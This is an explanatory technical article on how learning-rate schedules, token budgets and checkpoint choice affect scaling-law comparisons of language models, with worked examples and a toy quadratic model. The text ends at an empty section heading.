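# How Training Schedules, Token Budgets and Checkpoint Choice Change Scaling-Law Comparisons

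## What a scaling study compares

In a scaling study, researchers train a series of small neural networks, fit a formula to the results, and use the formula to predict how a much larger network will perform. Developers of large language models rely on these studies because they can usually afford to train their largest model only once. They have to choose its size, architecture and training text beforehand, based on far cheaper runs called proxy runs. A proxy run is useful if the design that performs best at small scale also performs best at large scale. Whether it does can depend on how the researchers interpret the small runs.

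### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens and measured in nats. A lower loss means the model predicts the text better. A loss of 3.0 nats corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 5 per cent for the correct token, and a loss of 2.5 nats to about 8 per cent.

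Three quantities drive the loss. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. C is the training compute, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOPs). For a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, C follows from the other two:

- Running one token forward through the model takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations.
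- The backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter, costs about twice as much (4N), because it needs gradients for the intermediate results as well as for the parameters. The total is 6N per token, so C ≈ 6ND.

At about six operations per parameter per token, a model with 1 billion parameters that trains on 10 billion tokens uses about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used this estimate in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, leaving out the part of the attention mechanism's cost that grows with the length of the text the model reads at once. That omission may matter for models with very long contexts, according to *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of 51 papers on scaling laws by Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025). When they refitted laws to two sets of ordinary training runs, the omission made no visible difference. Leaving the embedding table (the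 parameters that turn tokens into vectors) out of the parameter count mattered more, and changed the fitted law substantially on one of the two sets.

### The three-term law and the frontier

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, its training tokens or its training compute. The common form comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a study of over 400 models that people usually call Chinchilla, after the model it produced:

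L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, since text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from having only N parameters, however long the model trains. B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from stopping after D tokens. Researchers find the five constants by fitting the formula to the losses of finished runs.

At a fixed compute budget, increasing N lowers the second term but raises the third, because doubling N halves the number of training tokens. This example uses invented constants, with E = 2, A = 0.3, B = 1.2 and both exponents equal to one half, where N is in billions of parameters and D is in billions of tokens. A budget of 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations trains a 1-billion-parameter model on 25 billion tokens, for a loss of 2 + 0.30 + 0.24 = 2.54. The same budget trains a 4-billion-parameter model on only 6.25 billion tokens, for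 a loss of 2 + 0.15 + 0.48 = 2.63. With four times the compute, the larger model has the lower loss, 2.39 compared with 2.42.

Each model size has its own curve of loss against compute. Small models improve at lower compute but level off at a higher loss than large models can reach. The compute-optimal frontier is the lower envelope of these curves, the lowest loss reachable at each compute budget when both model size and token count are free to vary. Under the three-term law, substituting D = C/(6N) and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives αA/N^α = βB/D^β at the optimum. The best N therefore grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)).

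Hoffmann and colleagues put these two exponents at 0.46 and 0.54. They also read the frontier off their runs in two more direct ways. In one they trained each model size on four schedule lengths and picked the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. In the other they fixed a compute budget, trained models of many sizes to exactly that budget, and located the bottom of the resulting valley, a procedure known as an IsoFLOP sweep. Both gave exponents within 0.01 of one half. (Kaplan and colleagues had earlier concluded that N should grow as C^0.73, a disagreement in which the learning-rate schedule is one suspect.)

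*Skaling* (2026) alters the formula slightly by raising the sum of the second and third terms to a power, which lets the benefits of size and data reinforce each other. The condition for the best split stays the same, since raising a positive sum to a positive power doesn't move its minimum, but the predicted losses change. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fitted both forms to two architectures in *ArchSpace*, a public platform for testing model architectures. The *Skaling* form's predictions differed from the best measured losses by 0.13 and 0.11 per cent on average, against 0.48 and 0.62 per cent for the plain sum.

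Such fits can extrapolate well. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) predicted a loss of 2.74 nats for a run with ten times more compute than any in the fit, and the run reached 2.76. Marin, a community that develops language models in the open, extrapolated further. According to its *About Delphi*, the team used runs with 300 times less compute to forecast the final loss of a 25-billion-parameter model, registered the forecast before training the model, and came within 0.2 per cent.

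### From a frontier to a decision

A developer choosing a model size reads the best N for the available compute off the frontier. Choosing an architecture requires a frontier for each candidate. Wang and colleagues compare architectures at five budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations, using the same training data, tokenizer and validation text for every design. A proposal counts as an improvement if no alternative beats its curve at equal compute. Wang and colleagues then run a longer test of that proposal, training a 1-billion-parameter version on about 150 billion tokens. Dataset comparisons work the same way, but with the architecture fixed and the training text varied.

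Scaling studies compare candidates of any kind through a fixed-budget evaluation, which measures the loss each candidate reaches after the same stated budget, with its training planned for that budget. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a guide for high-energy physicists, recommends that only the budget should be the same for all candidates. Model size, token count, learning rate and batch size (the amount of data used for each update) can differ, so that each architecture is compared at its own best setting. Requiring two architectures to have the same parameter count could put one at a disadvantage. The budget can be measured in operations, processor hours, energy or unique training examples, and the guide warns that the ranking may depend on which is used.

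The word "planned" in that definition matters because the three-term law doesn't include the learning rate or the batch size. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) points out that such a law describes the best loss attainable for a given N and D, with everything else fully tuned. A loss therefore belongs in the fit only if it came from a good run for that number of tokens, and this depends heavily on the learning-rate schedule.

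### The learning-rate schedule

The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the parameters. A schedule is the rule that sets the learning rate at each step. Most schedules begin with a warmup, in which the learning rate rises from near zero to its peak. Warmup keeps early training stable and allows a higher peak. Towards the end of training, the schedule lowers the learning rate, which is called decay.

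Two shapes dominate. The cosine schedule starts to fall right after warmup and follows half a cosine wave down to a minimum, often a tenth of the peak. At step t the learning rate is

η(t) = η_min + ½(η_max − η_min)(1 + cos(π(t − W)/(T − W)))

where W is the number of warmup steps and T the total number of steps. Because T sits inside the formula, the researcher must fix the length of the run before it starts. Carrying on afterwards is a poor remedy: according to *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025), a run that resumes after its cosine has ended does worse than one with a cosine of the full length.

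The constant-then-decay schedule, often called WSD (warmup-stable-decay), holds the learning rate at its peak for most of the run and lowers it only in a short last phase. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) compared it with a cosine schedule on a 210-million-parameter model and found that the final losses matched almost perfectly when the last phase took up 20 per cent of the steps. A team using WSD does not have to fix the length of the run in advance, because it can begin the decay from any checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's parameters). *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) links the schedule's spread to the growing scale of training, for which a length fixed in advance was too rigid.

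With either shape, the loss drops markedly as the learning rate comes down, because smaller updates let the parameters settle instead of overshooting. *IMU-1* (2026), a report on training small language models, gives training losses of 3.125 with a cosine schedule, 3.125 with a constant rate and a 20 per cent decay, and 3.188 with a constant rate and no decay. These measurements are rough, since a 10 per cent decay came out worse than none and every loss is a multiple of 1/64, which looks like the rounding of a low-precision number format. Still, a 2 per cent gap is large in this field. In the law that Kaplan and colleagues fitted, loss falls as C^(−0.05), where C is compute, so a 2 per cent improvement takes about one and a half times the compute.

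### Two losses at 10 billion tokens

Suppose a laboratory is choosing between architectures A and B and has one training run of each, both with 1 billion parameters. After 10 billion tokens, A has a loss of 2.90 and B has 2.95. Both runs use cosine schedules, but A's schedule spans 10 billion tokens and B's spans 100 billion. At this point A's learning rate has just reached a tenth of its peak, while B's, ignoring warmup, is still at about 98 per cent of its peak.

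The two losses aren't comparable, because A's is a final result and B's is a snapshot from the first tenth of a longer run. This is true even though both models have seen the same number of tokens and used about the same compute. On a schedule planned for 10 billion tokens, B might have finished at 2.85 and beaten A, or at 2.92 and lost, and this run doesn't show which. The snapshot does overstate the loss B would have reached on that schedule. Hoffmann and colleagues noted that losses read partway through a cosine schedule planned for 130 billion tokens are higher than the same model would have reached on a schedule of the right length. In their own tests, performance dropped clearly once the schedule was more than 25 per cent too long, and B's is ten times the right length.

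Comparing both candidates at 10 billion tokens of the 100-billion-token schedule could still rank them wrongly, even though it treats them alike. Wang and colleagues trained one 1-billion-parameter model eleven times on about 150 billion tokens, varying only the peak learning rate and the batch size, and decaying the learning rate over the last fifth of each run. Just before the decay, the leading run had one of the lowest peak rates, and the eventual winner was eighth. During the decay the losses fell by between 0.09 and 0.18, generally more at higher peak rates, and the early leader finished last. The final losses of all eleven runs were within 0.025 of each other, so a difference of a few hundredths in how much a run gained from its decay was enough to reorder them. These runs compared training settings, and a change of architecture or dataset might affect the gain from decay less. Wang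 and colleagues require that the long test compare only final checkpoints, after the schedule has finished.

The same requirement applies to the frontier. *How to scale your HEP ML models* explains that, for a model of fixed size, a run planned for a given number of tokens reaches the curve of best losses only at its end. At every earlier point its loss is above that curve, so the loss curve of one long run is not the frontier.

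Anyone who compares candidates this way makes three choices, deliberately or by default. The first is how far the schedule has run when they read the loss. The second is the token budget, which can change which candidate wins even when every schedule is properly matched, as it did for the 1-billion and 4-billion-parameter models above. The third is which checkpoints enter the fit. Some groups use only the last one, some take the median of the last several, and some use many from the middle of training because they don't have the compute for enough separate runs.

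Many people depend on these choices. Wang and colleagues describe scaling-law comparisons as standard practice in industry and cite the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek as one example. Physicists on the ATLAS experiment at CERN have fitted Chinchilla-style laws to the networks that identify which kind of particle started a spray of debris. University groups may be the most affected, since limited compute often limits them to a comparison at a single small budget. Readers can't always check how published results were measured, because only 29 of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed reported how they took their measurements from the training runs.

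## Why the loss falls when the learning rate is lowered

We can use a one-parameter model to explain why a run has a higher loss before its learning rate decays than after, and to calculate the difference with simple algebra.

### One parameter and a noisy slope

Let x be the distance between the parameter's current value and its best value, and let the loss be a parabola:

L(x) = F + ½hx²

F is the floor, the lowest loss this model can reach. The curvature h measures how steeply the loss rises on either side. The true slope at x is hx, but training only ever sees an estimate of it from a small batch of text. Each step therefore uses hx + ξ, where ξ is a random error with mean zero and variance s. Plain gradient descent with learning rate η moves the parameter to

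x_new = x − η(hx + ξ) = (1 − ηh)x − ηξ

The factor (1 − ηh) pulls the parameter towards the bottom of the parabola, and the term ηξ knocks it away again. Write V for the average of x². The error is independent of x, so the cross term averages to zero and

V_new = (1 − ηh)²V + η²s

After enough steps the pull and the knocks balance, and V stops changing. Setting V_new equal to V gives V = ηs/(h(2 − ηh)), provided ηh lies between 0 and 2. The average loss above the floor is ½hV, so

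excess loss = ηs / (2(2 − ηh))

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?*, derived the same expression for each direction of a quadratic with many parameters. In their version, s equals c/B, where c is the noise from a single example and B is the batch size, so doubling the batch size halves the excess.

When ηh is small, the excess loss is close to ηs/4, so it is proportional to the learning rate and hardly depends on the curvature. More training at the same rate doesn't remove it, because the parameter has already settled into fluctuating around the minimum. Cutting the rate to a tenth removes about nine tenths of it.

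A low learning rate from the start would avoid the excess loss but slow the learning. Suppose the model has a second parameter with a curvature of only 0.001. At η = 0.1, its distance from the best value halves about every 6,900 steps, and at η = 0.01, about every 69,000. A high rate makes faster progress in these flat directions, but the excess loss remains until the rate is lowered.

### An invented ranking that reverses

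Suppose two models both have h = 1, but model A has the lower floor and noisier gradients. The numbers here are invented to illustrate the mechanism.

| | Floor | Noise variance s | Loss at η = 0.1 | Loss at η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.000 | 2 | 2.053 | 2.005 |
| Model B | 2.020 | 1 | 2.046 | 2.023 |

B's loss is 0.007 lower than A's at the high learning rate but 0.018 higher after the decay. The two settle at the same loss when η is about 0.077, so in this example lowering the rate by a quarter is enough to reverse their ranking.

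The loss takes some time to drop because V shrinks step by step. For a parameter that has settled at rate η, the schedule that lowers the loss fastest halves the rate at once and then uses η/(2 + kηh) at the k-th step after that. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this schedule in its analysis of decay. Starting from η = 0.1, A draws level with B after six steps but needs 180 steps to get down to 2.005. A decay that is too short would leave part of the excess.

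*Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) analyzes the same quadratic with a falling learning rate and shows that the parameter's remaining distance from the optimum shrinks roughly as one over the number of steps, rather than geometrically as it does at a constant rate. Lowering the rate removes noise but also slows any learning still under way, which is why most schedules do it late in training.

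The illustration is heavily simplified. A real model has billions of directions with different curvatures, and it is still learning when the decay begins, so its floor isn't fixed. The noise also changes during training. Language models usually train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each parameter, rather than plain gradient descent. The example also assumes that one model's gradients are twice as noisy as the other's, and real architectures may not differ by that much. (Training A with half of B's batch size would produce the same difference.) The example does show that a reversal needs only a small difference in floors and a larger difference in noise.

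### Cosine schedules of the wrong length

A run that stops before its cosine has finished still has a raised learning rate, like model A at the high rate. Hoffmann and colleagues measured the effect by training models for a fixed number of steps under cosines that were 1, 1.1, 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 5 times as long as the run, at two different run lengths. The cosine that was the same length as the run did best, and the 25 per cent limit mentioned earlier comes from these experiments.

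The cosine formula gives the learning rate at which each of these runs stopped. The middle column below assumes a minimum learning rate of one tenth of the peak, as Hoffmann and colleagues used, and ignores warmup. The last column shows where the invented model A would settle at that rate if its peak learning rate were 0.1.

| Cosine length relative to the run | Final learning rate, share of peak | Excess loss of invented model A |
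|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 0.005 |
| 1.1 | 11.8% | 0.006 |
| 1.25 | 18.6% | 0.009 |
| 1.5 | 32.5% | 0.017 |
| 2 | 55.0% | 0.028 |
| 5 | 91.4% | 0.048 |

A cosine schedule is nearly flat near its end, so making it slightly too long raises the loss only a little. Hoffmann and colleagues also tried matched cosines that ended at different rates, and found that decaying only to a fifth of the peak was clearly worse than decaying to a tenth. A cosine that is 25 per cent too long also leaves the rate at about a fifth of the peak, and in both tests the penalty became noticeable at around that level. This penalty also explains why every point they selected as the best loss for its compute came from the last 15 per cent of some run.

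*Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* repeats the comparison on a subset of SlimPajama, a cleaned collection of web text and other sources. At each step count, the cosine schedule of that length had the lowest perplexity (the exponential of the loss). Longer schedules had higher perplexity at that point but reached lower perplexity later, when their own learning rates decayed.

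How low the learning rate should finally go is less settled. Hoffmann and colleagues found little difference between ending at a tenth of the peak and ending at zero, with a slight advantage for the tenth. Later work mostly favours zero, at least for the loss. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) reports that a higher final rate consistently gave a higher loss than annealing to zero, and the SlimPajama study also found that lower final rates improved the loss. But the 1-billion-parameter SlimPajama model scored 45.88 on a set of standard benchmarks with the lower final rate and 46.26 with a cosine that ended at a tenth, a small gap from one pair of runs. When comparing candidates, it is safer to give both the same final rate, because the final rate itself affects the loss.

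A cosine loss curve also can't be extrapolated beyond its end, because much of the quick fall near the end comes from removing the excess loss, which can happen only once. Further training at the final rate makes slow progress, because the flat directions now move at a tenth of their former speed or not at all. Raising the rate again brings the bouncing back, and the loss jumps.

### A formula for the whole curve

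Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, proposed a formula for the loss at every step s of a run, under any schedule:

L(s) = L₀ + A·S₁^(−α) − C·S₂

S₁ is the sum of all the learning rates up to step s, which stands for the total distance the parameters have travelled. S₂, the annealing area, measures how far the rate has come down, with recent reductions not yet counted in full. Tissue and colleagues added that delay after an experiment in which they lowered the rate and then raised it again: the loss kept falling for a while after the rate had turned upwards. Formally, each step adds to S₂ a quantity m, where

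m_i = λm_(i−1) + (η_(i−1) − η_i)

and λ is 0.999 in their experiments. Each reduction in the rate therefore takes effect over roughly the next thousand steps, and eventually adds a thousand times its own size to S₂. The quadratic has a similar lag, because V needs time to shrink.

A fit to two 20,000-step runs of a 594-million-parameter model, one with a constant learning rate and one with a cosine schedule, gave L₀ = 2.628, A = 0.429, α = 0.550 and C = 0.411, with a peak learning rate of 0.0002. With these constants, the formula predicted the full loss curves of runs three times as long, under schedules not included in the fit, with an average error of about 0.2 per cent.

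With these constants, a complete decay of the learning rate from its peak to zero brings S₂ to at most 1,000 × 0.0002 = 0.2, so the annealing term can lower the loss by at most 0.082, however long the run. Over the second half of a 20,000-step cosine schedule, the formula gives a fall of about 0.081, and nearly three fifths of it comes from the annealing term. Extending that slope past the end of the run would overestimate further progress, because the annealing gain ends when the decay does.

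The same constants can compare schedules at two lengths:

| Schedule | Final loss, 20,000 steps | Final loss, 60,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.828 | 2.737 |
| Cosine to zero | 2.840 | 2.706 |
| Constant, then cosine decay over the last 10% | – | 2.667 |

At 20,000 steps the constant schedule reaches a lower loss than the cosine schedule, because cosine decay halves S₁ and the loss still depends strongly on S₁. At 60,000 steps each extra unit of S₁ lowers the loss by less, and the cosine schedule does better. Tissue and colleagues saw constant runs beat cosine runs at the shorter length, so the crossover isn't only a calculated result. Comparing a decayed model with an undecayed one at a small budget can therefore err in either direction.

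The formula describes the drop without deriving it, and its constants hold for only one combination of model size, dataset, batch size and peak learning rate. A team comparing two architectures would have to fit C separately for each, and a difference in C could reverse the architectures' ranking.

### A bound from convex optimisation

Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, started from mathematics instead of from loss curves. A convex function has a single bowl with no separate dips to get stuck in. For such functions there is a theorem that limits how far above the minimum the last step of gradient descent can be, given the schedule. It uses two other quantities: D, the distance from the starting point to the optimum, and G, a limit on the size of the gradients. With the best constant learning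 rate, the limit after T steps is

(DG/√T) × √(1 + H), where H = 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/(T − 1)

H grows like the logarithm of T. When the rate instead falls linearly to zero over a fixed last fraction of the run, the logarithm disappears from the bound. For a run of 100,000 steps, the bound is about 3.6 DG/√T with a constant rate and about 2.7 DG/√T with a decay over the last fifth. At a million steps, the coefficient for the constant rate rises to about 3.9, while the coefficient for the decay stays at about 2.7.

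When Schaipp and colleagues plotted this limit step by step, it had the shape of a real language-model loss curve, including the sudden drop when the decay begins. Because an actual run need not behave like a worst-case limit, they also looked for the drop in worst-case examples constructed by computer and in plain gradient descent on a convex problem with two parameters, and found it in both. When they varied the assumption about the gradients, the drop stood out only if the gradients did not shrink towards zero during training.

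The theory also predicted that a schedule that decays linearly throughout the run should use a peak learning rate about twice as high as one that decays only over the last fifth. A sweep with a 124-million-parameter model matched this almost exactly. The fully linear schedule reached a loss of 2.9535, compared with 2.9660 for the best run with the short decay.

The main weakness is that the theorem covers convex functions and plain gradient descent, while language models' losses are not convex and these models were trained with Adam. Schaipp and colleagues say they have no explanation for why the match is so close. They also don't settle why gradients stay large. The cause could be noise, as in the parabola above, or creases in the loss surface, where the slope changes abruptly. The loss also drops in their two-parameter example, which has creases and no noise, so the noisy parabola may be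 only one of the ways a decay can help.

### Looking at the loss surface directly

Researchers can also measure the loss along the straight line between two saved models by averaging their weights in varying proportions. The SlimPajama study did this for checkpoints from before and after the decay, and the loss fell smoothly the whole way. The decay seems to take the model down into a basin it was already beside, with no barrier to cross.

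Wen and colleagues ran the same test on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2. Along the line between the 20-billion-token and 25-billion-token checkpoints of a constant-rate run, the loss fell and then rose again. Along the line from the 20-billion-token checkpoint to the end of a decay that began there, the loss fell steadily. This is what we would expect if the two constant-rate checkpoints were on opposite sides of a valley and the decay moved the model from one side to near the bottom.

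They describe the loss surface as a river valley with steep walls and a gently sloping river along the bottom. At a high learning rate, the model bounces between the walls as it travels downstream. Under assumptions that include a straight river, they proved that the distance travelled downstream is proportional to the sum of the learning rates, and that the extra loss from bouncing is proportional to the current rate. These quantities closely resemble S₁ and S₂, which Tissue and colleagues had found by fitting curves.

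Wen and colleagues also suggest where the walls come from. In their toy language, each city has its own distribution of residents' names, and the model predicts a name given a city. They proved that the curvature for a city equals the probability that two names drawn from it at random differ, so the direction is flat for a city where nearly everyone is called Ken and steep for one with many common names. At the optimum, the variance of the gradient for a city is the same quantity, which is the s of the parabola. If real text behaves this way, a dataset with less predictable text would gain more from decay, and comparing datasets before decay would put it at a disadvantage. This is an inference from a toy language with no grammar or long-range structure.

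Two studies from 2026 tested these ideas against each other. In *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay*, Belloni, Noci and Orvieto (2026) trained a 160-million-parameter language model and an image classifier with 334,000 parameters. Both gave the same pair of straight-line results as GPT-2, so the valley isn't specific to language or to transformers. The image classifier needed a decay over 35 per cent of the run to match a cosine schedule, while the language model used 20 per cent. They also tested how close the loss surface is to convex along the training path. At nearly every point they sampled, the downhill direction pointed at least partly towards the final weights, which makes the success of convex theory less surprising. This test covered only the path, so it reveals little about the rest of the surface.

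Belloni and colleagues also found that the largest curvature rose during the decay in both networks. This counts against the simple parabola, in which the curvature h is fixed. They propose that smaller steps let the model enter narrow parts of the valley that it had been jumping over.

*ScheduleFree+* (2026) argues that the river valley and the convex bound are compatible, because a long, straight, convex valley with walls of varying steepness would produce the same loss curves as a winding one. It adds that the convex bound, computed numerically, gives the same drops that appear in practice. The accounts agree that lowering the learning rate lowers the loss, but they disagree about why, and none of them yet predicts how large the drop will be for an architecture that nobody has trained.

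### Whether every model gains the same amount

Researchers could compare candidates without decaying the learning rate if decay lowered every candidate's loss by the same amount. The undecayed losses would all be too high, but their order would be right. Skipping decay would save a lot of compute, since the decay phases took about 79 per cent of the total in one recent study. *Through the River* (2025) notes that it is hard to judge a model's quality or forecast its final loss without decay, because the loss curve is nearly flat until the learning rate comes down.

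*Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studied models that fill in or correct many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. In tests on models of 25 million and 85 million parameters, lowering the learning rate over the last 20 per cent of training improved the loss by a constant factor and did not change the best initial learning rate or batch size. The improvement was about the same in the largest runs. Based on these results, the paper fitted its scaling laws to runs without decay.

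Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, tested that conclusion and disagreed with it. They trained ordinary language models of 47 million to 1.7 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens, with five learning rates and a range of batch sizes, and measured how much the loss fell when the learning rate was decayed over the last fifth of each token budget. The drop was larger for higher learning rates and smaller batches, as expected from ηs/4 with s = c/B. It also tended to grow with the number of tokens and was consistently larger for larger models at the same settings.

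The best learning rate was also up to four times higher after the decay than before it. Before the decay, the best rate was always the lowest one on the grid. This matches the parabola, where the settled run with the smallest η has the smallest excess loss. A team that chose its learning rate from undecayed losses would be selecting for low noise, and would probably pick a rate too low for the finished model.

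Differences between the two studies might explain the conflict. The diffusion study used a different kind of model and optimiser, and it scaled the parameters in a way that keeps the best learning rate steady across model sizes. It also used only its 25-million and 85-million-parameter models to test whether decay moves the best settings, although the gain from decay held up in its largest runs. Ajroldi and colleagues covered far more settings, and their study is the better guide for ordinary language models.

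Tissue and colleagues also found that the drop in loss from decay grew with the number of parameters, N, and they multiplied the annealing term in their formula by a power of N. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that the gain from a cosine decay appeared to grow with model size. If so, a frontier drawn from undecayed checkpoints would understate the performance of larger models at every budget.

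Learning rate decay may change the slope of a scaling law as well as its height. *Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws* (2026) studies a simplified network that can be analyzed exactly, and compares the theory with real training. The final loss fell faster as runs got longer when the learning rate was annealed than when it stayed fixed. A small change in slope matters more than a constant offset because its effect grows as the law is extrapolated further.

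A comparison made without learning-rate decay can still pick the right winner. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) fitted a scaling law to models that handle images and text, first at a constant learning rate, and then added an annealing-area term. The gain from decay grew with model size on plain text but not on image captions. Annealing reduced the difference in loss between early and late fusion, two ways of combining images and text inside a model, but it did not change the conclusion about which to prefer.

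## How the best training settings change with the token budget

A schedule that ends when the token budget runs out can still have a peak learning rate that is too high or too low for that budget. A lower rate leaves less noise but slows progress along the flat directions of the loss. A longer run has more steps to make up for the slower progress, so its best peak rate is lower. Batch size involves a similar trade-off, since a larger batch also reduces noise but leaves fewer steps for the same number of tokens.

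### Learning rate against run length

Developers could already find the best learning rate on a narrow model and reuse it on a wider one with μP (maximal update parametrization), which adjusts the initial weights and the learning rates of different layers as the model gets wider. In *Scaling Optimal LR Across Token Horizons*, Bjorck, Benhaim and colleagues (2024) asked whether the best rate also carries over from a short run to a long one.

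They trained more than 250 models with 50 million to 2.7 billion parameters on 25 to 800 billion tokens of web text. Every run in the main experiment used a batch of about half a million tokens and a cosine learning-rate schedule that ended at a tenth of its peak. For the 350-million-parameter model, they tried five peak learning rates at each of five token budgets, then added runs close to the best one. The final loss plotted against the logarithm of the peak rate was almost exactly a parabola, and they took the rate at its lowest point as the best.

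The best learning rate fell as the token budget grew, at every model size. For the 50-million-parameter model, it was 0.00154 at 25 billion tokens, 0.00061 at 100 billion and 0.00021 at 400 billion. Bjorck and colleagues summarized each model size with a power law in which the best rate is proportional to D^(−β), where D is the token budget. The exponent β was between 0.32 and 0.42 for models of 350 million parameters or more, and about 0.7 for the two smallest. They recommend β = 0.32 for models of at least 760 million parameters.

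A rule fitted to the 50-million-parameter model at 25, 50 and 100 billion tokens predicted the best learning rates for 200 to 800 billion tokens with errors of 10 to 15 per cent. Reusing the best rate from 100 billion tokens at 800 billion would have given an error of more than 250 per cent. The best rate still fell with longer runs when the small model used μP. Doubling the batch size of the 1.3-billion-parameter model raised the best rate, which then fell with run length at about the same pace as before.

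Bjorck and colleagues also applied the rule to Meta's Llama-1 models. Meta trained the 7-billion-parameter version on a trillion tokens with a peak learning rate of 0.0003, while extrapolating the rule gives a best rate of 0.000115. The researchers estimated that the higher rate raised the loss by at most 0.027 nats. They based both figures on runs of at most 100 billion tokens and never trained the model on a trillion, so their conclusion that Meta's rate was too high depends on the extrapolation being accurate.

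*Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws* reports the same contrast in a simplified network, where the best learning rate transfers across widths but not across run lengths. In this network, noise in the updates makes the best learning rate shift with run length, and the size of the shift depends on the task and the model. Two candidates in a comparison may therefore need different learning-rate corrections for the same change in token budget.

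### Deriving the square-root rule

Shulgin, von Rütte and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory*, obtained a rule from mathematics instead of from sweeps. They started from a proven limit on how large the gradient can still be after training. It covers a family of optimisers that includes Muon, a recent alternative to Adam, and a simplified version of Adam itself. For a long run with a constant learning rate and fixed momentum (how much of the previous update direction carries over into the next one), the limit is roughly

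C₁b/(ηT) + C₂/√b + C₃η

b is the batch size, η is the learning rate and T is Shulgin and colleagues' symbol for the token budget, so T/b is the number of steps. C₁b/(ηT) is the error from unfinished optimization, which shrinks as the learning rate or the number of steps increases. C₂/√b is the error from gradient noise, which a larger batch averages out. C₃η is the error from taking large steps on a curved loss surface.

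Only two of these terms contain η. Setting the derivative with respect to η to zero gives −C₁b/(η²T) + C₃ = 0, and therefore

η* = √(C₁b/(C₃T))

The best learning rate is proportional to b^(1/2) T^(−1/2), where b is the batch size and T is the token budget. Suppose a team finds that 0.001 is the best rate for a run of 1 billion tokens and then plans a run of 100 billion with the same batch size. The square root of 100 is 10, so the formula gives a rate of 0.0001 for the longer run. The exponent of 0.32 that Bjorck and colleagues measured would give about 0.00023 instead, and the exponent they measured for their smallest model would give about 0.00004. If the team also made the batch 100 times larger, the number of steps would stay the same, and so would the best rate.

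*Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues, 2025) also supports the square-root rule, which it derives by treating training as a continuous random process. In its language-model runs, the best learning rate changed with run length at a constant batch size, but stayed the same after the square-root correction. The full recipe also rescales weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero) and Adam's momentum settings.

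Shulgin and colleagues ran only a small check, training a 160-million-parameter model on up to 5 billion tokens. The best learning rate dropped from 0.003 to 0.001 after about 2.5 billion tokens with a batch size of 32, but had not changed by 5 billion with a batch size of 128. The rates they tried were about a factor of three apart, so the check supports the direction of the rule but can't test the exponent. The derivation also leaves out warmup, learning-rate decay and weight decay, and it bounds the size of the gradient, which is only indirectly related to the loss.

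Warmup may need adjusting as well. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) studies how the best warmup length changes with the length of the run. Overly long warmup in short runs is one possible cause of the disagreement between Kaplan and Hoffmann.

### The best batch size grows too

The same formula gives a best batch size. With η at its optimum, the limit becomes 2√(C₁C₃b/T) + C₂/√b. A very small batch leaves too much noise, while a very large one leaves too few steps. The best batch size is proportional to T^(1/2), and substituting it into the rule for η gives a best learning rate proportional to T^(−1/4). A 100-fold longer run would then need a batch 10 times larger and a learning rate about 3.2 times lower.

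*How to scale your HEP ML models* measures directly how the best learning rate and batch size change with the token budget. The experiments use one network with about 6.7 million parameters, trained to identify the particle that produced each spray of debris. Each token is one particle in the spray. The paper compares the final loss across a grid of learning rates and batch sizes at budgets of 4 × 10⁷, 4 × 10⁸ and 4 × 10¹⁰ tokens. As the budget grew, the settings with the lowest loss shifted towards larger batches and higher learning rates.

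This seems to contradict Bjorck and colleagues, who found that longer runs need lower rates. But their result is for a fixed batch size, and the landscape's lowest point is free to move in both settings. At any fixed batch size, the best rate in the physicists' landscapes also falls. Their fitted rule is

η* ∝ b^0.429 T^(−0.098)

and their best batch size grows as T^0.45. The budgets in the three landscapes span a factor of 1,000. Over that range, the rule lowers the best rate by a factor of 2.0 if the batch size stays the same. But the best batch size grows by a factor of 22, which on its own raises the best rate by a factor of 3.8. Together they make the rate about 1.9 times higher. In exponents, 0.429 × 0.45 − 0.098 is about +0.10.

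The growth in batch size came from the mix of tasks. The network learned four auxiliary tasks, such as finding where each particle track originated, alongside its main one. When the physicists trained it on the main task alone, the loss hardly depended on the batch size until the number of steps was very small, so the best batch size was almost undetermined. The best learning rate at the reference setting was 0.00029 for the main task alone and 0.00061 for all five. Both versions had the same architecture apart from the output layers.

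### Fits in which the best rate rises

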